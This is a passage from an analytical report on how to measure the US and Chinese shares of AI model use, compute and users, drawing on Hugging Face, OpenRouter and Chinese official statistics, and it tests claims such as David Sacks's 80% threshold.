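Each country has half of the downloads, but the Chinese model handles 99.9% of the requests. The nationalities could just as easily be reversed.

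Real data show the same pattern. In January 2026, DeepSeek had 128.2 million downloads and the French developer Mistral had 124.3 million. On OpenRouter, DeepSeek had 31.1% of the tokens processed by the top ten open models that month. All the non-Chinese models in that group together had 27.3%, so Mistral had at most that share and probably much less. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash went from nothing to 27.2% within about a month of its release, with no similar surge in downloads.

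Download counts also leave out closed-weight models, which lowers the American total much more than the Chinese one. In *China's AI Policies*, Jernite, Chen and colleagues counted the developers that had trained a model with at least 500 billion parameters by September 2026. Four of the six American developers keep their models closed, while all 12 Chinese developers have released at least one such model with open weights. China's 56% share therefore comes from a comparison that leaves out most of the leading American developers.

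### Count the models that people build

Developers can adapt an open-weight model by training it further on their own data, which is called fine-tuning, or by compressing it to fit on a smaller machine. If they publish the result on Hugging Face, they can tag it with the name of the base model, and researchers count these tags.

Adapting a model usually takes more effort than downloading one, so the number of adaptations is better evidence that developers are building on it. Lambert and Brand count only adaptations with more than five downloads and exclude copies that were only converted to another format. By their count, Chinese models were the base for 10% of new adaptations in November 2023 and 70% in February 2026. Almost all of that 70% were based on Qwen.

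| Date in 2026 | Models adapted from Qwen | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March | Over 100,000 | Luong |
| August | 151,448 | Constellation Research |
| November | Over 170,000 | 凤凰网 |

The March figure comes from *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China. The other two come from Hugging Face's reports, relayed by Constellation Research and by 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026). Constellation Research also quotes a rate of 180 to 210 new Qwen adaptations a day, which would add about 20,000 between August and the end of November, so the last two figures are consistent. In August, Qwen had more adaptations than Google's models (82,506) and Meta's (about 58,000) combined. Alibaba's own figure of over 300,000 is twice as high, perhaps because it includes other sites.

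Counts of adaptations are easy to inflate, since one person can upload hundreds of slightly different versions of a model. Lambert and Brand found a jump in June 2024 that was mostly spam. AI agents may add to the problem, because they created about one in seven new Hugging Face repositories (folders for models, datasets or apps) in September 2026. The counts also miss private adaptations. For example, a hospital that fine-tunes Qwen on patient records will almost certainly not publish the result.

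Unlike downloads, adaptations can sometimes show where users are. *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026) reports a South Korean think tank's study of 1,845 models that South Korean accounts published between January and August 2026. Chinese models were the base for 49.3% of them, American models for 35.9% and South Korean models for 14.9%. The Chinese share was 1.2% in 2023. Ma writes for a Chinese state newspaper, but the figures had already appeared in the South Korean press. They are some of the best evidence that developers outside China are building on Chinese models, though they cover only one country.

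Analysts can also check which models appear in code and research papers. Code that loads a model from Hugging Face usually includes the model's full name, so analysts can search for it in public code, but not in the private code that most companies write. 凤凰网 reports that among the latest papers from three leading AI conferences, three times as many used only open-weight models as used only closed ones. Researchers often need to inspect or change a model's parameters, which closed models don't allow, so this ratio can't be applied to businesses. It also doesn't separate Chinese open models from American ones, so it can't be used as a national share.

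### When an American company adapts a Chinese model

Cursor, an American company that makes a coding tool, has confirmed that it built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor's customers see an American product and pay an American company. Kimi K2.5 may have gained only a few Hugging Face downloads from this, however many people use Composer 2.

Longpre and colleagues describe two ways to assign credit for an adapted model, and consider both valid. Credit can go to whoever released the adapted version or, under what they call recursive model attribution, to the developer of the base model. Many companies also train new models on the answers of older ones, so a third possibility is to credit the developer of the model that produced the training data.

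| Model | Released by | Base model from | Training data partly from a model made in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | United States | China | Not known |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | China | United States | China |
| Inkling | United States | United States | China |

DeepSeek made the second model by training Meta's Llama on answers from DeepSeek's own R1. ATOM credits the model's 4.6 million downloads to China because it assigns each model to the country where the organisation that released it has its headquarters. Recursive attribution would credit the downloads to the United States.

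Inkling is harder to classify. The American company Thinking Machines trained it from scratch but used some synthetic data, meaning text written by other models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* cites it as an example of Western labs using Chinese models as teachers. Inkling has no Chinese base model, so recursive attribution assigns none of its use to China. That seems right for a national share, since otherwise a few thousand examples written by Chinese models could make an American model count as Chinese.

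For Composer, the best rule depends on the question. An investor asking who earns the money should credit the United States, while someone studying technical dependence should credit China, because Cursor started from a Chinese company's model. Cursor can keep using the weights it already has, but if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models, it would have to find another base for the next version of Composer or train one itself.

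## Estimate AI use inside China

Most people in China use AI in ways that international sources don't record. Microsoft acknowledges that its telemetry covers only part of the country. Yicai Global notes that OpenRouter's totals exclude consumer apps and cloud platforms, where most Chinese use takes place.

OpenRouter processed 252 trillion tokens in the week of 23–29 November 2026, or 36 trillion a day, according to its figures in 东方财富网's *是美国的11.9倍！中国AI大模型周调用量环比增近50%* (2026). Chinese models processed at least 66% of them, but mostly for customers outside China. Simplified Chinese made up only 5% of OpenRouter's tokens in the 2025 study. If that share still holds, the platform handles about 2 trillion tokens a day in the language. Chinese state institutes put the country's own use in June at 175 trillion or 500 trillion tokens a day, so OpenRouter handles about 1% of China's use at most.

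### Who publishes the domestic figures

An analyst who wants to include China therefore has to use Chinese sources, which measure several different things.

| Measure | Latest value | Publisher | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens a day, whole country | Over 175 trillion or over 500 trillion, June 2026 | State research institutes | Tokens that models process |
| Tokens a day, ByteDance | Over 180 trillion, June 2026 | The company | Use of its Doubao models |
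| Generative AI users | Over 700 million, mid-2026 | State internet centre | People of all ages |
| Doubao app's daily users | Over 200 million, first half of 2026 | Chinese press | People who use one app on a given day |
| Model calls on public clouds | 1,944 trillion tokens in 2025 | Market estimate in the press | Tokens processed on public clouds |
| AI computing capacity | 2,185 exaflops, June 2026 | Industry ministry | Peak speed of AI computing facilities |

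Most of these publishers have a reason to favour high token counts. Liu Liehong heads the National Data Administration, the agency in charge of China's data policy. In November 2026 he called tokens the "value anchor" of the digital economy and promised to find more uses for them (每经网, 2026). Yang's *The PRC's Token Economy Takes Shape* describes the agency's plan to supply more data as "fuel" for AI. The agency can cite rising token counts as evidence that these policies work. Provinces have joined in too, and Jiangsu alone lists 61 "token factories", token operation centres and "token supermarkets".

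ByteDance announced its total at an event for customers of Volcano Engine, its cloud business. Market researchers have less to gain from a high total, but they often sell their reports to the companies they rank.

Liu also said that China still has to improve its standards for metering and billing tokens. Until it does, publishers can differ in how they count, for example, cached input or a request that passes through an app, a cloud company and a model developer. If all three report the same tokens, the national total includes them three times.

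### Tokens: 175 trillion a day or 500 trillion

China used about 21,100 trillion tokens in 2025, according to the National Data Administration's yearly survey. Daily use rose from just over 1 trillion tokens at the start of the year to 100 trillion at the end (刘 and 刘, 2026, *指数级增长 2025年我国词元调用量约21100万亿*). It had reached 140 trillion by March 2026, a figure that Cheng and Hu (2026) attribute to Liu in *Surging artificial intelligence data usage reshaping economy*.

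The survey's previous edition, 全国数据资源统计调查工作组's *全国数据资源调查报告（2024年）*, had 14,400 valid responses from almost every industry. The rules in the National Data Administration's *全国数据资源统计调查制度* (2025) cite a law that obliges respondents to answer truthfully and completely. But a few companies process a large part of the country's tokens, so one mistake about ByteDance could affect the results more than thousands of accurate answers from small firms.

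The daily and yearly figures for 2025 are also hard to reconcile. Officials describe the growth as exponential, but smooth exponential growth from 1 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day would produce only about 8,000 trillion tokens in a year, and linear growth about 18,000 trillion. The yearly figure is 21,100 trillion. Either use jumped early in the year and then slowed, which is possible given DeepSeek's success that winter, or the daily and yearly figures count different things.

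The estimates for June 2026 differ much more. IT之家's *工信部赛迪研究院：我国人工智能推理数据量首超训练数据量，截至6月日均词元调用量超175万亿* (2026) gives over 175 trillion tokens a day, from CCID, a research institute under the industry ministry. 金融界's *国内Token日均消耗量2026年6月约500万亿，为2025年12月近4倍* (2026) gives about 500 trillion, from CAICT, another institute under the same ministry. The 金融界 article was written by AI, according to its disclaimer, but the 500 trillion figure also appears in *截至今年6月，中国日均词元调用量已突破五百万亿* (2026) from 人民日报, the Communist Party's main newspaper. According to TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026), this total measures "aggregate model processing activity rather than the number of users or models".

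Old figures stay in circulation too. In November, 央广网's *日均词元调用量增长超千倍 我国智能经济增长态势强劲* (2026) was still quoting March's 140 trillion from a new official report.

ByteDance's announcements help to show what is wrong. 李 (2026), in *火山引擎发布豆包大模型2.1 Pro 豆包日均Token使用量已突破180万亿、两年增长1500倍*, reports that its Doubao models were processing over 180 trillion tokens a day in June, up from 120 billion in May 2024. At the start of April the company's figure was 120 trillion. Subtracting ByteDance from the national totals should leave everyone else's use:

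| Trillion tokens a day | March to early April | June, lower total | June, higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole country | 140 | 175 | 500 |
| ByteDance | 120 | 180 | 180 |
| Everyone else | 20 | −5 | 320 |

Neither June result fits the spring figures. Everyone other than ByteDance can't have processed fewer than zero tokens, and their use probably didn't grow 16-fold in three months while ByteDance's grew by half. Most likely, the 140 trillion and 175 trillion figures leave out part of ByteDance's traffic, such as requests from its own apps, and the 500 trillion figure includes it.

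Market data also suggest that public-cloud calls are a small share of China's AI use. 证券时报's *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026) puts all model calls on China's public clouds in 2025 at 1,944 trillion tokens, 9% of the national total. ByteDance's Volcano Engine handled 49.5% of these tokens, or about 2.6 trillion a day. ByteDance says its token volume grew more than tenfold in the year to June 2026, so it processed up to 18 trillion a day in mid-2025. If that was typical of the year, only about 15% of its tokens came from public-cloud calls.

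CGTN's *China's token consumption to reach 100 quadrillion in 2026, says report* (2026) reports a forecast that China will use 100 quadrillion tokens in 2026. If China used 500 trillion a day from July to December, that would total 92 quadrillion and leave only 44 trillion a day for the first half of the year, less than half the official rate at the end of 2025. The forecast is therefore too low to be consistent with the 500 trillion figure. It is consistent with the 175 trillion figure only if use more than doubled after June.

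Jiangsu's monthly total passed 450 trillion tokens in October, or 14.5 trillion a day, according to 钛媒体's *截至10月底江苏月度词元调用量超450万亿*. That is 8% of the lower national total for June and 3% of the higher one. Jiangsu has about 209 exaflops of AI computing capacity, nearly 10% of the national figure, which is closer to its share of tokens under the lower total. This is only weak evidence for the lower total, because the token counts are four months apart and chips in Jiangsu can serve users in Beijing.

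The higher total is probably the better estimate of everything models process in China, since ByteDance's 180 trillion fits inside it. But this evidence isn't strong enough to discard the lower total, so a careful analyst would calculate China's share with both.

Company totals are not yet complete enough to estimate AI use inside China. A recent daily figure is hard to find for Alibaba, which has China's largest cloud business by revenue. Tencent reported that its Hunyuan 3 model had 68 times as many token calls as Hunyuan 2 in its first week, but calculating a share would require the number of calls to Hunyuan 2.

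### Users: 160 million or 700 million

The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), a state body that has published statistics on internet use since 1997, counts generative AI users.

| Date | Generative AI users | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 249 million | 17.6% |
| June 2025 | 515 million | About 37% |
| December 2025 | 602 million | 42.8% |
| Mid-2026 | Over 700 million | Over 50% |

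The figures for 2024 and June 2025 come from China Daily's *Generative AI users in China reach 515 million by June 2025* (2025), and those for December 2025 come from Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026). The latest figure, which CNNIC describes as an estimate, comes from 王's *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (2026). CNNIC isn't independent of the government, and in *第 57 次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026) it thanks the industry ministry, the statistics bureau and the Communist Youth League for their guidance.

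Microsoft estimated that 16.3% of working-age people in China, or about 160 million, used AI in the second half of 2025. CNNIC's count for that December is nearly four times as high. Differences in age coverage explain little of the gap, because CNNIC's count would have to include hundreds of millions of users under 15 or over 64 to account for it.

More than 200 million people used the Doubao app each day in the first half of 2026, according to a report by the Chinese news outlet LatePost that 凤凰网科技's *豆包大模型的日均tokens调用量达到180万亿* (2026) relays. An app's monthly users can't be fewer than its average daily users, so Doubao alone has more users than Microsoft estimates for all AI tools in China, and Microsoft's estimate must be far too low. CNNIC's figure of 700 million seems closer, but it isn't necessarily right. It includes people who use AI only occasionally, and testing it properly would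 take monthly figures for all the main apps, with duplicate users removed.

Replacing Microsoft's count for China with CNNIC's raises China's share of the world's AI users from about 18% to 46%. Microsoft's estimate for late 2025 was 860 million users worldwide. With CNNIC's 602 million users for China, the world total becomes 1.3 billion. The 46% share is probably too high, because a CNNIC-style survey might find more users in other countries as well.

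CNNIC also asks what people use AI for. According to 央视新闻's *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人！最新报告发布* (2026), 76% of users use it to answer questions, 47.8% for pictures or video, and 32.5% for work summaries, minutes or slides. In CNNIC's 2025 survey, over 90% of users said a Chinese model was their first choice. This supports crediting nearly all AI use in China to Chinese developers, although a share of users isn't the same as a share of use.

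CNNIC reports that more than 30% of manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan (nearly $3 million) use AI. This figure isn't comparable with the US Census Bureau's 25%, which includes very small firms.

### Spending is the weakest measure

Doubao also shows why revenue is a bad measure of Chinese AI use. LatePost reported that the app earned less than 1 million yuan (about $140,000) a day, mostly from commissions on online shopping, so counting revenue would miss almost all of its more than 200 million users.

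A reliable total for spending on AI in Chinese clouds is also hard to find, but an analyst can get a rough figure for model calls:

spending = tokens sold × average price per token

金融界 gives an average price of 6.8 yuan for Chinese models in the second half of 2025, presumably per million tokens. At that price, the 1,944 trillion tokens on public clouds would have cost about 13 billion yuan, or nearly $2 billion. Real spending was probably lower, because large customers get discounts and cached tokens cost less. The estimate also leaves out companies that rent chips and run models themselves, which may be the larger market.

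By 2026 the average Chinese price had risen to 13.46 yuan, against about 118 yuan for typical foreign models released that year. If a country processed half the world's tokens at the Chinese price and the rest were sold at the foreign price, it would get about 10% of the revenue. This price gap helps explain why Chinese developers earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic despite very high traffic.

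### Convert exaflops into H100e

China's government measures AI hardware by total computing speed instead of the number of chips. Xinhua's Korean-language report *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026) gives the industry ministry's figure for the end of June 2026 as 2,185 exaflops, up 177% in a year. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second.

Since the total speed is already known, converting it to H100e only requires dividing it by the peak speed of one H100 at the same precision. Precision is the number of bits in each calculation, and the press reports don't state which one the ministry uses. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, twice as many 8-bit ones, and about half as many with 32-bit inputs. If the official figure uses 16 bits:

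2,185 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (990 × 10¹²) = 2.2 million H100e

| If the official figure uses | June 2026 (2,185 exaflops) | End of 2025 (1,590 exaflops) |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations | 1.1 million H100e | 0.8 million H100e |
| 16-bit operations | 2.2 million H100e | 1.6 million H100e |
| 32-bit operations | 4.4 million H100e | 3.2 million H100e |

The total for the end of 2025 comes from CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). Epoch AI estimated that China had about 1.2 million H100e at that date, or 1.86 million with smuggled chips. The 16-bit result falls between these two figures, so 16 bits is a reasonable guess for the precision used. China would then have about 7% of the world's 22 million H100e, compared with 4% or 15% at the other two precisions.

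Even if the ministry confirmed that it uses 16 bits, the result would not be fully comparable with Epoch AI's figures, which use a chip's 8-bit speed if it has one. A chip that performs 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second but can't do 8-bit operations counts as 0.8 of an H100 in the 16-bit conversion and 0.4 by Epoch AI's method. If none of the chips in China could do 8-bit operations, the June total would be 1.1 million H100e instead of 2.2 million.

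If the official total includes many old chips, it also overstates how much modern AI the country can run. Eight of Nvidia's V100s, which date from 2017, have about the same 16-bit speed as one H100, so they add about one H100e to the total. But they use much more electricity for the same work, and few companies would choose them to run a large new model.

Some of the capacity may also be idle. Xinhua reports an operating rate of 71.4% for the country's computing facilities but doesn't define the term. If it means AI chips are busy 71.4% of the time, China was using about 1.6 million H100e in June. If it means 71.4% of the racks have power or a tenant, actual use could be much lower. Local governments can announce a new data centre long before it has customers, and Liu warned in November against low-quality duplicate construction.

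The official figure covers computing power inside China, so it belongs with the shares by location. It leaves out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and includes any chips in China that serve foreign customers.

### Leave out China's home market, then include it

With these domestic figures, we can estimate Chinese developers' share of world use both including and excluding China. The share of users is easier to estimate. Microsoft's figures for late 2025 imply about 700 million AI users outside China. Chinese services had about 6% of the world's chatbot visits in August 2025. If they also had 6% of the users outside China, they would have about 42 million users there.

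| Count of users in China | Chinese share, China excluded | Chinese share, China included |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, about 160 million | 6% | 23% |
| CNNIC, 602 million | 6% | 49% |

The calculation treats everyone in China as a user of Chinese services, which is slightly wrong because some people there reach ChatGPT through VPNs. It also treats a share of visits as a share of users. No plausible correction to either assumption would change the result nearly as much as including China does.

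Tokens show a similar jump. In early October 2026, OpenRouter and Google's API together handled 495 trillion tokens a week, and Chinese models had between 87 trillion and 153 trillion of them. China's domestic use at June's rate adds 1,225 trillion a week by the lower count or 3,500 trillion by the higher one. (OpenRouter requests that DeepSeek answers from its own servers in China may appear on both sides, but they are too few to matter much.)

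Adding these numbers would understate the American share. The Chinese totals probably include consumer apps, while the 495 trillion leaves out American consumer apps and most of what American companies sell through their own interfaces. Nobody publishes a total for this missing traffic, so the table shows results for three possible values, on the assumption that all of it goes to American models.

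| Missing traffic outside China, trillion tokens a week | China excluded | China included, lower count | China included, higher count |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18–31% | 76–80% | 90–91% |
| 1,000 | 6–10% | 48–51% | 72–73% |
| 3,000 | 2–4% | 28–29% | 51–52% |

The row with no missing traffic is certainly wrong. A total of 1,000 trillion is about three times what Google's API handles, which seems low for OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and all the consumer apps together. The Chinese figures are also four months older than the others, so they understate use inside China in October. Within these limits, Chinese models could have roughly a quarter to three-quarters of the world's tokens. Outside China, their share is probably 10% or less.

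Whether to include China in the denominator depends on the question. An analyst studying exports, or how much other countries depend on Chinese AI, should leave China out. People there have little access to American chatbots, so their use of Doubao doesn't show what a customer in Jakarta or Nairobi would choose.

The denominator for shares of total AI use should include use inside China. Someone forecasting demand for chips and electricity, or asking which developers learn from the most users, needs to count requests from China the same way as requests from anywhere else.

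The choice also affects trends. In the row with 1,000 trillion missing tokens and the lower Chinese count, if domestic use in China doubled and nothing changed elsewhere, Chinese models' share of world use would rise from about 48% to 64%, even though no customer outside China had switched to them.

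## Check a strategic claim against the measures

Chinese models probably process 10% or less of the tokens used outside China, but they could process between a quarter and three-quarters of the world's total. With a range that wide, people can find a figure to support almost any claim about who is winning. An analyst should decide what a claim means before looking for a number to test it.

1. Restate the claim so that it names a layer, a unit, an attribution rule, a denominator and a date.
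2. Write down what result would refute it.
3. Choose the measure that fits the restated claim, even if another one is newer or easier to find.
4. State how much of the relevant use the measure covers and which way it probably errs.
5. Look for a second measure with different errors.
6. Report a range. If the claim is true at one end and false at the other, say that the data don't settle it.

For example, "China is winning in AI" could become the testable claim "in November 2026, models from Chinese developers processed more than half of all tokens outside China". Chinese models had at least 53% of OpenRouter's tokens in mid-November. This gives the claim only limited support, because OpenRouter handles at most about a third of the combined traffic of OpenRouter and Google's API, and its customers are unusually willing to try cheap models.

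Vercel's gateway would be a weak second measure because it also leaves out what developers sell directly. Web visits are a better one because they include developers' own chatbots, and the Chinese share of visits was about 6% in August 2025. That figure is old and counts visits instead of tokens, so it can't refute the claim alone. Together with the estimate of 10% or less, though, it makes the claim look false.

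### The measures on one page

The last column gives the likely error when someone uses the row as a worldwide figure for the thing in the first column.

| Measure | US share | Chinese share | Date | Likely error in the Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New AI computing power, by chip designer | Over 90% | 8% at most | 2026 | Too high, because it is an upper bound |
| AI computing power, by owner | At least 71% | Just over 5% | End of 2025 | Too low, because it leaves out smuggled chips |
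| AI computing power, by location | 72% | About 10% | October 2026 | Too low if trade records miss smuggled chips |
| Cloud revenue, by company | 79% | 10% | Third quarter of 2026 | Too low, because ByteDance is missing |
| AI revenue of eight model developers | 91% | 9% | October 2026 | Too high, because Google is missing |
| Model use, from OpenRouter's tokens | 25–33% | 67–75% | November 2026 | Too high, because most American traffic bypasses routers |
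| Model use, from a survey of firms | At least 86% | 1–4% | Mid-2025 | Too low, because it is old and some firms don't know or won't tell |
| Chatbot use, from website visits | 93% | 6% | August 2025 | Probably too low, because it is old and leaves out apps |
| Model use, from Hugging Face downloads | 35% | 56% | November 2023 to March 2026 | Too high, because closed models are missing |
| AI users, by where they live | 7% | 17% | First quarter of 2026 | Too low, because Doubao is missing |
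| All tokens, including use inside China | 25–75% | 25–75% | 2026 | Unknown, because most American totals are unpublished |

If we averaged these rows into one score, the result would depend mostly on which rows we included. In the Rhodium Group index from the first section, the average score for cloud, models and applications is 2.8 for the United States and 1.5 for China. Adding raw materials and connected devices puts China ahead, with 2.0 to the United States' 1.7. Goujon and colleagues give a separate verdict for each layer, which is much more useful.

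An average also hides bottlenecks. A country with 35% of the world's chip production and 35% of its model use has the same average as a country with no chip production and 70% of model use. But if foreign chip makers stopped selling to both countries, only the second would be unable to add computing power.

### David Sacks's 80% test

David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, has given an unusually testable definition of winning the AI race, with a threshold and a date. In a June 2025 speech reported in MeriTalk's *Sacks Lays Out How US Can Win AI Race, Warns of Repercussions*, he said that the United States will have won if American technology is "80 percent of global compute" in five years. The reasoning is that technology companies win when other people build on their products, and market share measures how many do.

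The unit has since changed. A month later, Sacks spoke of American companies having 80% of the AI market and said that if Huawei had 80%, the United States would have done something very wrong, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation* (2025). In September 2025 another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, said that "the metric is market share" and that the race covers chips, models and applications. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) adds that Krishnan suggested counting tokens, which is hard to do for Chinese technology.

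The United States passes, narrowly misses or fails depending on which version we use:

- American designers supply over 90% of new AI computing power, so it passes on chips.
- American companies have about 79% of cloud revenue, which is just short.
- American models have at most about 75% of the world's tokens if use inside China counts, so it fails on tokens.

If we leave China out, American models probably pass on tokens too. These results only describe 2026, and the deadline is 2030.

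Krishnan's version has another difficulty. If the aim is for the world to use the whole American stack, a request should count only when its chip, cloud and model are all American. None of the measures in the table shows this, but we can calculate limits for it from the shares of each layer:

highest possible share = smallest layer share

lowest possible share = sum of the layer shares − 100% × (number of layers − 1)

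Suppose that 90% of the world's requests run on American chips, 80% in American clouds and 60% on American models. The share of requests that use the full American stack could then be anywhere from 30% to 60%. The low figure is possible because American chips and clouds often run Chinese models, as in the Brazilian example.

The June 2025 version is the easiest to check. By its terms, the United States will not have won if American-designed chips have a share below 80% in mid-2030. In July 2026, after Kimi K3 took first place on a coding leaderboard, Sacks warned that the United States was in danger of losing, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). A strong Chinese model may lead to a higher share later, but it wouldn't count as an American loss under the 80% test, which doesn't measure quality.

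The US government is trying to raise the American share through its AI export programme. The International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) describes the centre as the main gateway for exporting American AI, which the government now calls "SI". In November 2026 the Commerce Department said it had selected the first 33 packages, each put together by several companies, and would take applications for specific foreign deals from 30 November.

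Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that the programme could end up approving deals that companies would make anyway. If so, a higher American share in 2028 wouldn't show whether the programme worked. One way to find out is to track the applicants that the government turns down. If most of them complete their deals anyway, companies probably don't need the government's approval to win the business.

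### "Chinese models lead global AI use"

China Daily's *Chinese models lead in weekly global AI usage* (2026) is a good example of Chinese state media's version of the claim. It reports that Chinese models processed 62.22 trillion tokens on OpenRouter from 21 to 27 September, against 14.2 trillion for American ones, and that China had been ahead for 22 weeks in a row. It describes Chinese models as "firmly holding the top spot globally".

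The two sums probably cover only the most popular models, as they did in the other weekly reports. They also leave out Space Bunny Alpha, a model of unknown nationality from an anonymous developer. It appeared on OpenRouter that Wednesday and had processed nearly 14 trillion tokens by the end of the week, about as many as all the American models in the comparison. China Daily mentions speculation that the Chinese company MiniMax made it. An analyst should leave it unassigned until somebody confirms who made it. Even if it were American, China would still lead among these models by 62 trillion tokens to 28 trillion.

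The data support a Chinese lead on OpenRouter, and by August Chinese models seem to have had a majority on Vercel too. But the data don't show that Chinese models lead "globally", as OpenRouter's own notes on its rankings make clear.

A better argument for the headline would start with AI use inside China, which OpenRouter barely records. Chinese institutes' figures for June come to 1,225 trillion or 3,500 trillion tokens a week. We can then ask how much unrecorded traffic American models would need to overtake Chinese ones:

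| Count of use inside China | American traffic needed beyond OpenRouter and Google's API |
|---|---|
| 1,225 trillion tokens a week | About 900–1,040 trillion |
| 3,500 trillion tokens a week | About 3,200–3,300 trillion |

The first amount is about three times what Google's API handles, and the second is about ten times. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the American consumer apps could plausibly reach the first together, but whether they could reach the second is harder to judge. If those companies published weekly totals that added up to more than 3,300 trillion, that would refute the claim on either count, as long as Chinese use hadn't grown much since June.

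Even if the claim proved true, the main reason would be use inside China. China Daily also quotes Zhong Xinlong, of a Chinese state research institute, who says usage isn't necessarily the same as technological leadership or commercial success.

### Nvidia's argument about Huawei

Nvidia argues that export controls hand markets to Huawei. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) summarises Jensen Huang's view that tighter controls would speed up China's efforts to supply itself and waste a chance to keep China dependent on American computing power. Huang can again press this view. *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (Dille, 2026) reports that he was back as chief executive by 30 November and due to testify to Congress that week.

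Krishnan similarly argued in 2025 that Nvidia's sales in China take revenue from Huawei and slow its development. At the same event, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that selling chips to China is self-defeating because the chips help Chinese companies improve their models. Both could be right, since a sale can raise the American share of chips and lower the American share of models.

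Inside China, the shipment figures fit Nvidia's argument well. Its sales there fell 44% in a year, and Huawei now ships almost as many chips. It's much less clear that American controls caused this. In September 2025 Beijing told its technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips, as Axios noted, and in 2026 it held back H200s that Washington had approved. Nvidia can reply that Beijing wouldn't have pushed for self-reliance without the earlier controls. Shipment data can't settle this, because they don't show what companies would have bought under other rules.

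The data so far give the argument little support outside China. Huawei's total 2026 output is under 4% of Nvidia's in computing power, and most of it stays in China.

Rhodium Group has estimated how many times more computing power the United States would have in 2030 than Chinese companies could use, under a looser and a stricter policy. In the looser one, Chinese companies rent American computing power through the big American cloud companies. In the stricter one, Washington enforces its rules on rentals and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

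| US policy | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Looser | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter | 17 times | 5 times |

If Huang is completely right, strict controls cause fast growth in Chinese production and loose ones keep it slow. The choice is then between the top left and bottom right of the table, and the American lead is fivefold in both. If he is wrong and policy makes no difference to Chinese production, stricter controls give a bigger lead in either column. Judged only by the lead in computing power, then, the looser controls Nvidia argues for can at best match strict ones.

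But the two fivefold leads would be very different for Nvidia. In the first, Chinese companies would depend partly on American chips, and in the second they would rely much more on Huawei's. Nvidia's argument is about that dependence, so testing it requires measuring each chip designer's share of China's market as well as the lead in computing power.

The best evidence for Nvidia's claim would be Huawei winning large orders in countries free to buy American chips. Evidence from China could count most strongly against it. If Beijing lifted its restrictions and Chinese companies quickly went back to Nvidia, Huawei's gains would look temporary. If Huawei's output kept growing just as fast after several years of looser American controls, it would be hard to blame the controls for that growth.

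### Are Chinese models capturing developing countries?

Goujon and colleagues make a strong case for worrying that China could become the default supplier of AI infrastructure for industry, especially in countries trying to become manufacturing hubs. Many countries have little computing power of their own, and cheap open-weight models let their companies use good AI on hardware they control. China also makes much of the world's network equipment and many of its devices.

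That is a forecast. The web data only partly support the claim that Chinese models are already capturing these countries. Wang and Siler-Evans found that the Chinese gains in 2025 were largest in developing countries and in countries with close ties to China. Chinese services had more than 10% of visits in 30 of the 135 countries studied. Because the study counted only American and Chinese services, the American share was at least 90% in the other 105.

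Restrictions on American services, as in Belarus, may also account for some of the highest Chinese shares.

The warning is more convincing for businesses than for people who use chatbots. Wang and Siler-Evans report that Chinese models cost a sixth to a quarter as much as American ones, but most people never notice, because the chatbots have free versions. A software company in Nairobi that pays for every token would notice, but web traffic data doesn't count such customers.

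Better evidence would look like a count from South Korea, where researchers found that Chinese models were the base for 49% of the models that local developers published in early 2026. But South Korea is rich, so the result is weak evidence about Kenya or Indonesia. Researchers could repeat the count in developing countries, add phone apps to the web data, and leave out countries where American services aren't freely available. If Chinese models then had less than 10% of use in most of the remaining countries, the warning would be wrong as a description of the present. If they had a majority among developers but a small share of chatbot visits, "capturing" would be a fair word only for the developer market.

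### When a biased series still shows a trend

People who cite OpenRouter often say its bias doesn't matter because they care about the direction of the trend. That works if the bias stays the same, just as a bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high can still show that its owner is losing weight.

For a source that records only part of the market, the relationship is:

recorded ratio = true ratio × (coverage of Chinese models ÷ coverage of other models)

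The ratio here is tokens from Chinese models divided by tokens from all other models. If the source covers Chinese models three times as well as the rest, the recorded ratio is three times too high, but it still doubles when the true ratio doubles. Changes in coverage, however, distort the trend. If the source begins to attract more customers who prefer Chinese models, the recorded ratio rises even if the wider market hasn't changed.

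A large enough change can be meaningful despite this problem. The July edition of Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports that open-weight models had 11% of tokens in April. Vaughan-Nichols reported 56% for August. If the definition stayed the same, the ratio of open-weight tokens to all other tokens rose about tenfold. The true ratio could have stayed flat only if Vercel's coverage of open-weight models improved about tenfold relative to its coverage of other models in those four months.

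OpenRouter has different customers, and its figures moved the same way. It reports that open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 31% in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in late November 2026, an eightfold increase in the ratio of open-weight to closed tokens. Not all open-weight models are Chinese, but Chinese models probably received most of the open-weight traffic on both platforms by the end.

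The two series could still share an error, because agents inflate token counts in both. As a check, open-weight models' share of spending on Vercel also rose, from under 4% in June to 14% in August. It therefore seems safe to say that Chinese models gained a lot of ground in 2026 among developers who use routers and gateways. Neither series includes people who use ChatGPT, so the trend may not apply to them.

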